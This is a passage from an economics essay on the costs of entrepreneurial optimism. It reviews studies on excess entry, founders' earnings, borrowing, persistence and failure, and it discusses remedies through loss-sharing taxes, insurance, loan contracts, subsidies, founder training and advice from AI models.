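Suppose realists would start 1,000 firms. Ten are major innovators that each benefit other people by $10 million, and the other 990 are ordinary businesses that each benefit them by $5,000. The average benefit is about $105,000. Optimism adds 200 more ordinary firms, and each of their founders loses the equivalent of $7,500, as in the first example.

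| | Using the average benefit | Using the additional firms' actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to others from 200 firms | $21.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Founders' loss | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Net effect | $19.5 million gain | $0.5 million loss |

The firms that optimism adds are probably less valuable than the average firm. In the model by Dell'Era and colleagues, the people optimism brings into business are less able than the realists they displace, while the most able people would have started firms anyway. The survey evidence also suggests that optimistic owners aren't especially well prepared. If an additional firm displaces a better one, the benefits the better firm would have produced count as a loss.

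But a few major successes could reverse the result. In the example, the additional firms would cover their founders' losses if one in 4,000 became a major innovator, compared with one in 100 among the firms that realists would start. A study of a few hundred small businesses would probably include no such firm, even if the true rate were several times higher than one in 4,000. An ordinary firm may also benefit other people by less than $5,000, or harm them if it mostly takes customers from rivals. If each ordinary firm instead cost other people $20,000, about one in 360 of the additional firms would need to become a major innovator.

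The persistence that Howes and colleagues describe is more likely to produce large benefits, because it affects founders who would have started anyway, including the most promising ones. Another year of work by someone close to a new drug could be worth more to other people than hundreds of additional cafés. To estimate that benefit, researchers would need to compare equally promising projects whose founders differ in optimism, including projects that spent more money and still found nothing.

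## Counting the costs of mistaken optimism

A founder's mistaken optimism can impose costs at every stage of a venture, from the decision to enter a market to the bills left unpaid at the end. The founder bears some of these costs, while lenders, suppliers and rivals bear others. Some apparent costs are only transfers between parties.

### Entering crowded markets

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested whether confidence in one's own skill leads too many people to enter a market. In each round, participants learned how many places the market had, then decided simultaneously whether to enter. The entrants who ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In a market with four places, the top four received $20, $15, $10 and $5. Nine entrants would break even as a group, while twelve would lose a total of $30.

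Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and a test of puzzles or trivia taken at the end decided it in others. The same people played both kinds of round, so a taste for risk should have affected both equally. More of them entered when the ranking depended on skill. Participants also forecast how many people would enter. Most entrants expected the group to lose money but themselves to make a profit, so they had foreseen the heavy entry but overrated their own rank.

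Camerer and Lovallo told some recruits in advance that the experiment would reward knowledge of trivia. These volunteers entered even more often, and as a group they lost money in most rounds. Each seems to have forgotten that the other volunteers were also good at trivia, an error that Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. A talented cook who opens a restaurant may likewise forget that most competitors can cook too.

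The result may not apply to everyone, because six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 women and 59 men, and found only very weak evidence that profits were lower when ranking depended on skill. Volunteers who knew about the trivia entered less often than other participants, mainly because the women among them stayed out. Those women scored lower on the quiz than the men, so their caution was sensible. In a second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, skill made no difference to entry.

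Entry also depends on how hard the task looks. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then asked each to choose one to compete on. Each group of 40 competed for a $45 prize on one quiz and a $90 prize on the other, and people who ranked higher on their chosen quiz had a better chance of winning. The easy quiz attracted 107 people, and it made little difference which quiz carried the larger prize. Expected winnings averaged $2.52 for those who chose the easy quiz and $5.09 for those who chose the hard one.

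People crowded into the easy quiz even though they underestimated their own scores. They underestimated other people's scores even more. In a second experiment, participants could take a small gamble instead of competing, but 64 percent still chose the easy quiz and only 21 percent the hard one. Asking people to estimate their rivals' scores before they chose had almost no effect.

These participants lost money by crowding into the easy quiz, but the group as a whole did not. The prizes came to $135 for every 40 people whatever they chose, so the crowding only shifted money to the people who took the hard quiz. In a real economy, crowding can also reduce the total, as in the earlier example of the new café, and a more difficult business that nobody attempts might have added much more.

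Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma found that founders, and professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, explained their decisions mainly by their own competence and paid little attention to rivals. Collins reports in *Overconfidence* that, in the accompanying experiment, too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. Cain and colleagues also compared 118 American industries and found higher entry rates in those that people rated as easier to succeed in, after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. The ratings may have been right about where small firms do well, so this comparison can't show that the additional entry was a mistake.

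### What optimistic founders earn

If optimists enter business too readily, they should earn less there than less optimistic founders do. Dawson and colleagues tested this with British Household Panel Survey data from 1991 to 2008, following 618 employees who later started a business and 7,367 who remained employees. They measured optimism as the average gap between people's financial forecasts and their results while they were still employees. For future founders, they left out the last year before the switch, because someone who unexpectedly lost a job that year would look like an optimist. They then examined later earnings, controlling for each person's earlier pay and financial results.

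Among business owners, each standard deviation of additional optimism was associated with earning £283 a month less, about a fifth of their average earnings of £1,382, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about £560. Among people who remained employees, the same increase in optimism was associated with earning £48 more. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32 percent more than the others. Dawson and colleagues describe this as optimists earning some 30 percent less, but the correct figure is about 24 percent.

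Bad luck probably doesn't explain why founders who looked optimistic later earned less. It can make a realist look like an optimist by pushing results below a sensible forecast, but earnings should recover after a temporary setback. Such a recovery is probably why employees who looked optimistic went on to earn more, and it should have raised the founders' later earnings too.

Optimists may earn less because they start worse businesses or because they run their businesses badly, for example by choosing a risky strategy with a lower average payoff or by relying on their own skill when they should hire an expert. Dawson and colleagues favor the first explanation. They argue that if bad management were the cause, realists should earn more than both pessimists and optimists. Instead, earnings fell steadily as optimism rose. But the study had only 618 founders, so it could easily have missed a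 modest peak in earnings among realists.

Another trait could cause both the optimism and the low earnings. Dawson and colleagues did not control for other psychological traits, and they couldn't think of one that would lower founders' earnings but not employees'. A taste for risk is one possibility. They cite research by Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos in which risk-tolerant people were more likely to start a business and earned less from it. Sensation seekers also tend to underestimate risk.

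Even if optimism causes the gap in earnings, the gap doesn't measure the average optimist's loss. Suppose everyone could earn £1,700 a month in a job, and potential business earnings are spread evenly between £500 and £2,500. Realists start a business only if it would pay more than £1,700, so realists who start one earn £2,100 on average. Optimists who overestimate their business earnings by £400 start one whenever it would really pay more than £1,300, so those who start one earn £1,900 on average, £200 less than the realists.

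But two-thirds of these optimists would have started a business anyway, and their optimism cost them nothing. The remaining third earn an average of £200 less than they would have in a job, so the average loss across all the optimists is about £67. The gap is three times as large because it compares the optimists' earnings with those of other business owners instead of with what they would have earned in the jobs they gave up.

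### Borrowing to start

Many founders start their firms with borrowed money. In *The borrower's curse*, an early account of how optimism affects them, de Meza and Southey (1996) argued that excessive optimists dominate among new entrants, and that this explains why small firms often fail, why they rely on bank loans rather than outside shareholders, and why banks turn some applicants away. The title echoes the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the people most eager to borrow for a new firm are often those who most overrate it.

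Optimists prefer borrowing to selling shares because a loan leaves them with less than a share sale would only if the business fails, which they consider unlikely. Suppose a founder needs $60,000 for a business that is equally likely to bring in $200,000 or $20,000. If we ignore interest, an investor who knows the odds would accept any deal that returns $60,000 on average. The founder could offer a loan that repays $100,000 after success and the whole $20,000 after failure, or a 54.5 percent share of the business, which pays about $109,000 after success and $11,000 after failure.

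A founder who thinks the chance of success is 80 percent expects to pay $84,000 for the loan and about $89,500 for the share deal, so the founder takes the loan. The loan leaves the founder with either $100,000 or nothing, which is worth $25,000 on the square-root scale used earlier. The share deal would have left about $91,000 or $9,000, worth about $39,400. The founder loses $14,400 by choosing the loan, and nobody gains that amount, because the investor does equally well either way.

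The model by Coelho and colleagues adds the effect of borrowing on effort. Debt creates moral hazard because borrowers have less reason to work hard when part of any success goes to the bank. Optimists overrate what their effort achieves, so they work harder, and up to a point this offsets the weaker incentive. But they also take out loans that a realist would refuse. An optimist who thinks a loan is barely worth taking is worse off for taking it, given the true odds, and in the model, more optimistic borrowers lose even more.

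In the basic version of the model, where everyone is equally able, redlining (a bank's refusal to lend to a whole group at any interest rate) would benefit a group that only just qualifies for loans. Economists often assume instead that the rejected applicants lose a valuable opportunity. If applicants differ in ability, redlining also stops some people who would have done well, and it could do more harm than good.

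The bank's beliefs partly determine how the loss from a bad venture is divided. Suppose a founder borrows $100,000 and offers $40,000 of home equity as security. The venture has a 60 percent chance of bringing in $150,000 and otherwise brings in nothing, so it loses $10,000 on average. The founder thinks the chance of success is 85 percent and will accept either of the loans below. The bank sets the repayment so that it expects to break even.

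| Bank's estimate of the chance of success | Repayment after success | Founder's average result | Bank's average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (correct) | $140,000 | −$10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 80 percent | $115,000 | $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$10,000 |

If the bank knows the odds, the founder bears the whole loss. If the bank is optimistic too, it charges so little for the loan that the founder gains on average, and the bank bears the whole loss plus the founder's gain. The cheaper loan moves $15,000 from the bank to the founder but doesn't change the total loss.

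French data fit the idea that optimists borrow for weaker firms. Landier and Thesmar (2009) found in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* that optimists' firms tended to grow less, close sooner and make less profit. Optimists also put in more effort, as in the model by Coelho and colleagues, and used more short-term debt. This debt gives the lender control if the business does badly, when an optimistic founder might otherwise make poor decisions.

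#### An experiment with smaller prizes

Coelho and colleagues also report an experiment with 85 students at the London School of Economics. The students practised a simple task, such as counting off two minutes to within ten seconds or guiding a hoop along a wire without touching it. Before playing for real, they made a series of choices, and the researchers later picked one at random to decide their winnings.

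Some of the choices were between £8 for succeeding at the task and a stated chance of winning £8. The prize was the same either way, so attitudes to risk should not have affected the choice. A student who preferred the task to a 40 percent chance but not to a 60 percent chance presumably thought their own chance of success was between the two. On average, students believed they had about a 50 percent chance, but only 27 percent succeeded.

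In the other choices, students could take a certain £4, representing a job, or a larger prize paid only if they succeeded, representing what a founder keeps after repaying a loan. When the prize was £8, 58 percent of the students chose it, and they received only £2.40 on average. The average across all students was about £3.07. If the prize had been too small for anyone to choose, every student would have received £4.

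A lower prize can therefore leave people with more money by keeping them out of a bad bet. This holds only up to a prize of about £13, above which a 30 percent success rate would make it worth betting on oneself.

The more confident students were willing to compete for smaller prizes, but they were no more likely to succeed. Telling half the students the overall success rate beforehand made no difference to their choices. Enjoyment of the task can't easily explain those choices, since everyone played it whatever they had chosen.

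Founders may know more about their prospects than these students did, since many have worked in their trade for years and the students had practised for only a few minutes. The experiment also measured only the optimists' own losses. The money they failed to win stayed with the researchers, whereas a founder who leaves a productive job for a bad venture reduces the economy's output.

### Carrying on too long

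Optimism can also make people slower to quit. Coelho and colleagues summarize Thomas Åstebro's 2003 study of independent inventors, whose inventions had about a 7 percent chance of reaching the market. Of those that did, about 60 percent lost money, and the average return was minus 7 percent even without counting the inventors' time. Many inventors continued despite good advice that they had almost no chance of making money. In later research with Jeffrey and Adomdza, Åstebro found that inventors overestimated their performance more than the general population did.

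Some inventors may have understood the odds and gone ahead because they liked risk or small chances of large gains, which the title of Åstebro's 2003 study lists as alternatives to optimism. Since so few inventions reach the market, an estimate of the average return could also leave out the rare one whose profits would have covered many failures. An invention that loses money for its inventor may still be valuable to other people.

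The cost of persisting includes only what an inventor spends after they should have stopped. Suppose an inventor has already spent $20,000 and needs another $30,000 for a 3 percent chance of earning $300,000. On average, continuing brings in $9,000 and so loses $21,000. The first $20,000 is gone whatever the inventor does next. If spending it was a mistake, it belongs to the cost of entry, and including it here as well would count it twice.

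A founder can persist too long even while responding sensibly to bad news. Suppose a year of poor sales is twice as likely at a bad firm as at a good one, and founders quit once they put the chance that their firm is good below 40 percent. All three founders below have bad firms, and each additional year costs each of them $20,000 compared with a job.

| Founder | Initial belief that the firm is good | Poor years before quitting | Extra cost compared with the realist |
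|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 50 percent | 1 | – |
| Optimist who learns correctly | 80 percent | 3 | $40,000 |
| Optimist who gives bad news half its proper weight | 80 percent | 6 | $100,000 |

The first optimist errs only in the initial belief, which falls from 80 percent to 67, then 50, then 33. The second also learns too slowly, which does more harm than the initial error. Advice before the firm opens could help both founders, but the second would also need someone to point out how much each bad year should lower that belief.

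An experiment by Bryan Gibson and David Sanbonmatsu found a similar pattern in gambling. After losses, optimists kept gambling longer than pessimists and lost more money. *Failing to Learn from Failure* argues that optimism also impedes innovation by entrepreneurs. Large companies with optimistic chief executives, by contrast, have higher patent counts, but they also have other managers and a board who can question a failing project.

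How long a firm survives is a poor measure of how willing its founder was to quit. A weak firm can run out of money early even if its founder wants to continue, and lenders with short-term loans can refuse to renew them. This may explain why optimists' firms in France closed sooner, even though persistent founders should keep their firms open longer.

### Paying for failure

The loss to society when a firm fails differs from the sum of its debts. Suppose a restaurant closes after a year. The founder put in $50,000 of savings and gave up a $70,000 salary. The bank lent $80,000, and suppliers delivered $20,000 of food that the restaurant never paid for. Customers paid $90,000, which was what the meals were worth to them, and the restaurant spent all of it. The bank then seizes the kitchen equipment and sells it for $30,000 to another restaurant, where it is worth $70,000.

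| Person or business | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Founder | −$120,000 |
| Bank | −$50,000 |
| Suppliers | −$20,000 |
| Buyer of the equipment | $40,000 |
| Total | −$150,000 |

The restaurant used $240,000 of goods and services, plus work by the founder that would have been worth $70,000 elsewhere. It produced $90,000 of meals and left behind equipment worth $70,000, so the loss is again $150,000. Adding the unpaid debts to this figure would count the same food and equipment twice.

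This is the cost of the failure, which may differ from the cost of optimism because a realist might have opened the same restaurant. To estimate the cost of optimism, an analyst would need to average the results of all the ventures that realists would have turned down, including those that succeeded.

Other borrowers may end up paying the bank's share of the losses. Banks expect some loans to fail and charge enough interest to cover them. If they can't tell weak borrowers from strong ones, they charge both the same rate, and the strong borrowers pay for the weak ones' failures. The higher interest is a transfer as long as the strong borrowers still take out loans. If it deters some of them, society also loses the firms they would have started.

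Suppliers and customers have no such protection unless they also raise their prices or ask for payment in advance. Coelho and colleagues point out that people often ignore the harm a firm's failure does to these groups. The researchers also question the common argument that start-ups deserve credit for most new jobs. Because so many start-ups fail, within a year or two they also destroy more jobs than established firms do, and a count of new jobs leaves out these losses.

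### Workers and capital in the wrong firms

An optimist can also harm the economy without failing, by attracting workers and capital that another firm would have used better. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Occupational Choice under Optimistic Beliefs* (Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto, 2018) adds a capital market to the kind of model discussed earlier, so optimists bid up the cost of capital as well as wages.

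The higher wages and capital costs are mostly transfers. To see how much is lost, suppose two founders compete to hire 100 workers. Each firm's output is $100,000 times the founder's ability times the square root of the number of workers. One founder has an ability of 1.2 and knows it, while the other has an ability of 0.8 but believes it is 1.2. If both judged their ability correctly, the more able founder would hire 69 workers and the other would hire 31. Instead they hire 50 each, and the competition raises everyone's pay by about 18 percent.

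| | Effect of the optimist's mistake |
|---|---|
| Optimist's profit | −$80,000 |
| Abler founder's profit | −$75,000 |
| Workers' pay | $127,000 |
| Total output | −$28,000 |

The two founders lose $155,000 between them, but most of it goes to the workers. Only $28,000 is lost output, which arises because some workers have moved from the firm where they would have produced more. The abler founder loses almost as much as the optimist despite making no mistake.

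If both founders overrated their ability by 50 percent, no output would be lost. Neither would gain an advantage in hiring, so they would still hire 69 and 31 workers but pay them 50 percent more. This would move about $361,000 from the founders to the workers. The calculation assumes a fixed number of workers and firms, so it excludes people whom optimism draws away from productive jobs.

Pessimism can do as much damage as optimism. If the abler founder mistakenly believed their ability was 0.8 and the other founder was a realist, each would again hire 50 workers. Output would fall by the same $28,000, but this time wages would fall too. So even when managers' forecasts are correct on average, workers can end up at the wrong firms if some managers are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Bachmann and Elstner's estimate, mentioned earlier, suggests that this kind of loss may be small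 among established firms.

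## Comparing optimism with insurance, taxes, contracts and better forecasts

Even where optimism gets worthwhile ventures started, it is worth keeping only if nothing else would start them with a smaller loss. The 400/40 venture replaces a safe income of 100 with either 400 or 40. An optimist who starts it with a true 30 percent chance of success is about 45 worse off, so another method could start it with a much smaller loss.

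### Taxes that share losses

Suppose the government takes 30 percent of whatever the founder earns above 100 and refunds 30 percent of any shortfall below it. The founder then ends up with 310 after success and 58 after failure. A realist will start the venture if its chance of success is above 52 percent, down from 67 percent without the tax.

The optimist still starts the venture when its true chance of success is 30 percent, but the tax halves the loss to about 23. The treasury gains about 14 on average, because it collects 90 from each of the three ventures in ten that succeed and refunds 18 to each of the seven that fail. The table shows what happens at other rates.

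| Rate of tax and refund | Chance of success a realist requires | Founder's result at a 30 percent chance | Treasury's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 percent | −45 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 52 percent | −23 | 14 |
| 50 percent | 42 percent | −11 | 24 |
| 80 percent | 27 percent | 2 | 38 |

At a rate of 30 percent, the founder and the treasury together still lose about 9. At 80 percent, both gain, and even a realist would start the venture.

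The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave explained in 1944 why a tax can encourage people to take risks. A government that takes the same share of gains and losses acts like a silent partner, reducing the average reward and the swings in the same proportion. An investor who would put $7,000 into a risky asset without the tax can put in $10,000 with a 30 percent tax and face the same gains and losses, while the government bears the rest of the risk. Founders usually can't add a fraction of a firm in this way, so for them the tax works by making a single firm less risky.

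The refund is essential. Without it, a realist facing a 30 percent tax on gains would require a 69 percent chance of success, slightly more than with no tax. Many tax systems let owners deduct a business loss only from other income or later profits, and a founder who has failed may have neither.

Also, most of the loss in this example is salary the founder gave up, which doesn't appear on a tax return. An ordinary income tax can still offset part of this loss if it is combined with a flat payment. Suppose everyone pays 30 percent of their income and receives a flat payment of 30. The employee still has 100, the successful founder has 310 and the failed founder has 58, as before.

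High tax rates weaken the incentive to work. In an earlier example, long hours raised a firm's average earnings by $22,500 but were as unpleasant to the founder as losing $10,000. The founder would still work those hours under a 30 percent tax, which leaves $15,750 of the extra earnings, but not under a 60 percent tax, which leaves $9,000. The 80 percent rate in the table would therefore suit only ventures whose success depends little on the founder's effort.

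Sharing losses can also make optimism more harmful. Without the tax, a founder who overestimates every chance of success by 40 percentage points starts any version of the venture whose true chance is above 27 percent. With a 30 percent tax, the same founder starts any version above 12 percent, including some that lose money on average. At a true chance of 15 percent, the founder would keep the job without the tax. With the tax, the founder starts the venture and ends up 34 worse off, and the treasury loses about 2. A government that shares founders' losses therefore has more reason to want their forecasts to be accurate.

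### Insuring people who start firms

Some countries have tried narrower forms of protection. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, studied a French reform that took effect in 2001 and became widely known during 2002. Before the reform, unemployed people who started a business lost their benefits and couldn't reclaim them if it failed. After the reform, they could go back to claiming their remaining benefits for up to three years. The benefits agency also topped up a new owner's income to the level of those benefits.

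Suppose someone's benefits are €1,000 a month. The agency adds €600 if their new business earns €400 and nothing if it earns €1,500. Someone certain to earn €1,500 gains nothing from the reform, and someone certain to earn €400 has no reason to start. The reform helps people who don't know how much they will earn and dislike the risk, and the risk-sharing claim is about these people.

Hombert and colleagues estimate that unemployed people started about 5,700 firms a month in 2002 and 9,000 a month in 2006. Other changes in the economy could have caused some of the increase, so they compared industries where most new firms are sole proprietorships, such as taxi driving, with industries where few are, such as film production. The number of new firms grew by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries most exposed to the reform than in the least exposed quarter.

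If risk had mainly been keeping out people with poor prospects, the new firms should have been worse than earlier ones. They were no more likely to close and about as likely to hire someone within two years, which a quarter of new firms did. Their founders were about as well educated as earlier founders and about as likely to plan on hiring.

The evidence is weaker for the firms that existed only because of the reform. Hombert and colleagues estimate that these firms were about 7 percentage points less likely to hire than other new firms and about 7 points less likely to close. But they made up only about one in eight new firms in the most exposed industries. Even if they had been 15 points less likely to hire, the average hiring rate would have fallen by less than 2 points, a drop that could easily have gone undetected.

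The new firms created between 9,000 and 24,000 jobs a year, while small established firms in the same industries lost about 8,000. Some of the gain came from moving work to better firms, because workers at new firms each produced about €7,000 a year more than those at shrinking established firms. Hombert and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at roughly €350 million, with another €100 million going from the benefits agency to founders.

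These results suggest that fear of a bad outcome was keeping some capable people from starting firms. We can't use them to estimate how much risk deters people in general, because the old rules penalized the unemployed for starting a business, and the reform removed that penalty.

#### A job to come back to

Employees who start a firm also risk not finding an equally good job if it fails. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2022), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, studied a Canadian reform that let new mothers return to their old job after as much as a year, about five and a half months longer than before. The reform covered women who gave birth on or after December 31, 2000. Those who gave birth a few days earlier were otherwise similar but did not qualify, so the cutoff created something close to an experiment. The study used fathers to check for other changes at the turn of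 the year.

Five years later, the longer leave had raised the share of mothers who were entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points, or about 45 percent, with a margin of error from 11 to 80 percent. The reform increased the number of women whose firms were incorporated, had employees or earned more than the median. Gottlieb and colleagues found no clear increase in weaker firms, but many of those would have closed before the 2006 census.

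The reform also extended paid leave, at 55 percent of earnings up to a limit. Quebec already had long job protection, so mothers there gained only the extra paid leave, and their rate of entrepreneurship did not clearly change. The right to return therefore seems to have been necessary, but might not have been enough without some income. The effect was concentrated among women from industries where leaving to start a business and then returning reduces pay the most. It was also stronger in industries where firms often fail, and in those that need little capital, where trying out an idea is cheap.

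This fits the earlier example, in which the option of returning to a $70,000 job lowered the chance of success a realist needed from about 55 percent to 11 percent. Gottlieb and colleagues did not estimate the reform's effect on welfare, and employers bear the cost of keeping a job open. They mention that Sweden gives workers up to six months of protected leave to start a business, which would test the idea on people without a new baby.

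#### How far insurance can go

Moral hazard limits how much protection anyone can offer. The French reform covered only modest losses for a limited time. An owner earning less than their benefits had little immediate reason to earn more, since each extra euro reduced the payment by a euro, but they could claim the unpaid benefits later. Employers might also have turned employees into contractors so that the state would pay part of their income. Hombert and colleagues found no sign that this was more common in the industries most exposed to the reform.

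So Hall and Woodward's conclusion that founders backed by venture capital can't be insured doesn't apply to every founder. But neither reform protected anyone who had put a million dollars of savings into a company.

Insurers can also lose money on optimists. Suppose a policy on the 400/40 venture pays the founder 30 after failure and costs 45 after success. If the chance of success is 40 percent, the insurer breaks even. A realist with that chance will buy the policy, start the venture and gain the equivalent of about 3, whereas the same founder would lose about 37 without insurance. But an optimist who has a 20 percent chance and thinks it is 60 percent will also buy the policy, and the insurer will lose 15 on average. If half the customers are such optimists, the insurer has to raise its price after success from 45 to 70 to break even. The realist still gains, but only by about 2. With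 more optimists or a smaller benefit from insurance, realists would stop buying it.

### Contracts that limit the damage

A lender can limit how long an optimistic founder acts on a forecast, though it can't make the forecast more accurate. *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, by Landier and Thesmar, models how a short-term loan does this.

Suppose a founder borrows $80,000 for a business that has a 60 percent chance of a good first year. If the first year is bad, the original plan is worthless, but a scaled-back version would still bring in $100,000. A realist would scale back, while an optimist who was certain of the plan would blame bad luck and carry on until nothing was left.

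With a short-term loan, the founder repays about $67,000 after a good first year. After a bad one, the founder can't pay, so the lender takes over, scales the business back and keeps the $100,000. The lender receives $80,000 on average. With a long-term loan, a realist can promise to repay $80,000 whatever happens, because even the scaled-back business would cover it.

| | Repayment after a good first year | What the founder keeps of the $100,000 after a bad one |
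|---|---|---|
| Short-term loan | $67,000 | Nothing |
| Long-term loan to a realist | $80,000 | $20,000 |

The realist chooses the long-term loan because it leaves something to live on after a bad year. The optimist expects a good year and chooses the short-term loan because it looks $13,000 cheaper. The lender doesn't need to know which founder is the optimist, because each chooses a different loan. The short-term loan also saves money, because if an optimist with a long-term loan carried on after a bad year, the lender would receive nothing and would need about $133,000 after a good year to break even.

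The short-term loan therefore prevents wasteful persistence, but it also leaves the optimist with more risk, since they lose the whole business after a bad first year. It does not discourage people from starting businesses they would be better off avoiding.

The earlier French data, in which optimists used more short-term debt, cover firms that started or changed hands in 1994 and 1998. Landier and Thesmar compared founders' growth expectations with later sales, and measured short-term debt mainly by overdrafts. An unlucky first year could produce the same pattern without any optimism, because a firm might run up an overdraft and also fall short of a sensible forecast. To reduce this problem, they also used the forecasting errors founders made three years later, since people who were too hopeful at the start tended to remain so.

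According to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, an earlier version of the research found that optimists with short-term debt tended to perform better. This fits the idea that lenders forced them to adapt, but lenders may also have offered the loans to better firms.

Lenders can also use covenants, which are conditions that let them step in when a firm is doing badly. *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes a model in which firms choose tighter covenants when more information is likely to arrive before someone has to decide whether to continue. This effect is stronger when the manager is more optimistic and disappears when the manager and the lender start with the same beliefs.

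### Subsidies for starting up and for inventing

Governments often try to increase the number of new firms by making it easier to borrow. The US Small Business Administration has guaranteed loans since 1953, and a British scheme in the early 2000s was meant to back about 5,000 loans a year to people banks would otherwise have rejected. The usual justification is that banks can't tell good applicants from bad ones, so they turn away some who would succeed.

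This justification fails if optimistic applicants are better off without a loan, as Coelho and colleagues argue. Their model points to a tax on lending to new firms, but they recommend only that governments withdraw the subsidies. They worry that governments could use people's mistakes as an excuse for bad policies, and that politicians may be too optimistic about their own ability to improve matters.

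A loan guarantee is also a poor way to share a founder's risk because it protects the bank. The founder can still lose their savings, and may borrow more because the guarantee makes the loan available.

Coelho and colleagues suggest that nearly the opposite policy may help, which is to protect some of a borrower's property from creditors. In the earlier example of a $100,000 loan secured by $40,000 of home equity, the venture lost $10,000 on average. If the law protected the home, the bank would have to collect about $167,000 from a successful venture to break even. The venture could bring in only $150,000, so a realistic bank would refuse the loan and the founder would be $10,000 better off. The law would also stop some people with good ventures from borrowing, which is the usual objection to it.

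The case for subsidizing innovation is different because it rests on benefits to other people. The research project described earlier would lose its inventor $5 million on average. Leaving risk aversion aside, a grant of slightly more than that would persuade a realist to go ahead, and society would gain about $230 million on average. An optimist might do the project without a grant, but would bear the loss personally.

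A payment to every new firm has no such advantage. Suppose 1,000 firms would start anyway and a subsidy of $10,000 per firm leads to 100 more. The government pays $11 million, or $110,000 for each additional firm. Most of this is a transfer to founders who didn't need it, but the additional firms may still be worth less than they cost. If an ordinary firm benefits other people by about $5,000, as in the earlier example, the $10,000 subsidy is larger than the benefit that justifies it.

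The two kinds of subsidy are hard to tell apart in practice, because many founders describe an ordinary business as an innovation and may believe it. A grant that covers part of research costs is easier to defend than one that pays people for registering a company, because officials can at least check whether the research took place.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Telling people the odds may have little effect, as it did in the experiment by Coelho and colleagues. Founders may respond better to evidence about their own idea, and several randomized trials have tested training in how to collect it.

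The first trial, by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues, followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. Half of them also learned to work as scientists do, by setting out a theory of why their business should succeed, deriving predictions from it and testing them. For example, someone planning a meal-delivery service might predict that office workers will pay $12 for lunch, and try to sell them a few meals at that price before renting a kitchen. Because both groups received training, any difference between them should come from the scientific method rather than extra attention.

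*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three more, covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Founders who learned the method were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two major changes to their business, and less likely to make none or to keep changing direction. On average, their firms performed better. SDA Bocconi's *The science of navigating business uncertainty* reports that the estimated effects were similar across the trials.

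Camuffo and colleagues see the additional stopping as a benefit, because it saves people from spending time and money on projects with no potential. They suggest that the training makes founders more aware of what could go wrong, so they demand better evidence before they consider an idea valuable. But a higher standard of evidence can also make people give up on good ideas.

Suppose a good idea is worth $100,000 to a founder, a bad one costs $20,000, and training leads 15 more founders to drop their ideas. If one of the 15 ideas was good, the founders as a group gain $180,000. If three were good, they lose $60,000. So the number of founders who stop is not enough to judge the training, and nobody can observe what the abandoned firms would have earned.

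Revenue is a better indicator. If the training only made founders timid, more of them would stop, but average revenue across all participants, counting those who stopped as earning nothing, would not rise. The better performance in these trials suggests that founders were not giving up at random. Revenue excludes what founders earn after returning to a job, so it would understate the training's benefit. It could also miss the loss of a very rare success, because a sample of 759 firms would be unlikely to include one.

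Even perfect forecasts wouldn't solve the problem of undiversified risk, since a realist would still turn down the 400/40 venture at a 30 percent chance of success. Besharov's work suggests that accurate forecasts could also leave timid founders too cautious. Training protects founders from their mistakes, but it could reduce the number of worthwhile ventures unless someone also shares the risk.

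### Advice from AI

Founders can now ask a language model to assess their plans. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested how such advice affects people's confidence. They use "overconfidence" to mean overestimating the chance that an answer is right, which is closer to optimistic bias as the term is used here.

Sun and colleagues generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the training data of the five models they tested. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. People answering questions from the same set were right 66 percent of the time and thought they were right 70 percent of the time.

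In a second experiment, people answered the questions and could then revise their answers and their confidence. Seeing a model's answer, with or without its stated confidence, made people 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate. But their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, widening the gap between the two by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. When that confidence was relatively low, the model's advice made people more confident without making them any more accurate.

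The models included GPT-4o and o1. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these effect sizes may be out of date. The questions also had definite answers, unlike most questions about a new business.

Sun and colleagues model when the extra confidence affects welfare. If people only have to give an answer, greater accuracy makes them better off and the bias does no harm. But if they also have to decide how much to invest, the bias leads them to invest too much, and the loss can exceed the gain from better answers.

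In this welfare model, bias can only do harm, because a person with accurate beliefs would already invest the right amount. Suppose a founder should invest $1,000 for each percentage point of the chance of success. If the chance is 60 percent and the founder thinks it is 70, they invest $70,000 instead of $60,000. However, if excessive caution also makes them invest a seventh less than their forecast justifies, they invest the right amount, $60,000, and advice that corrected only the forecast would reduce this to about $51,000.
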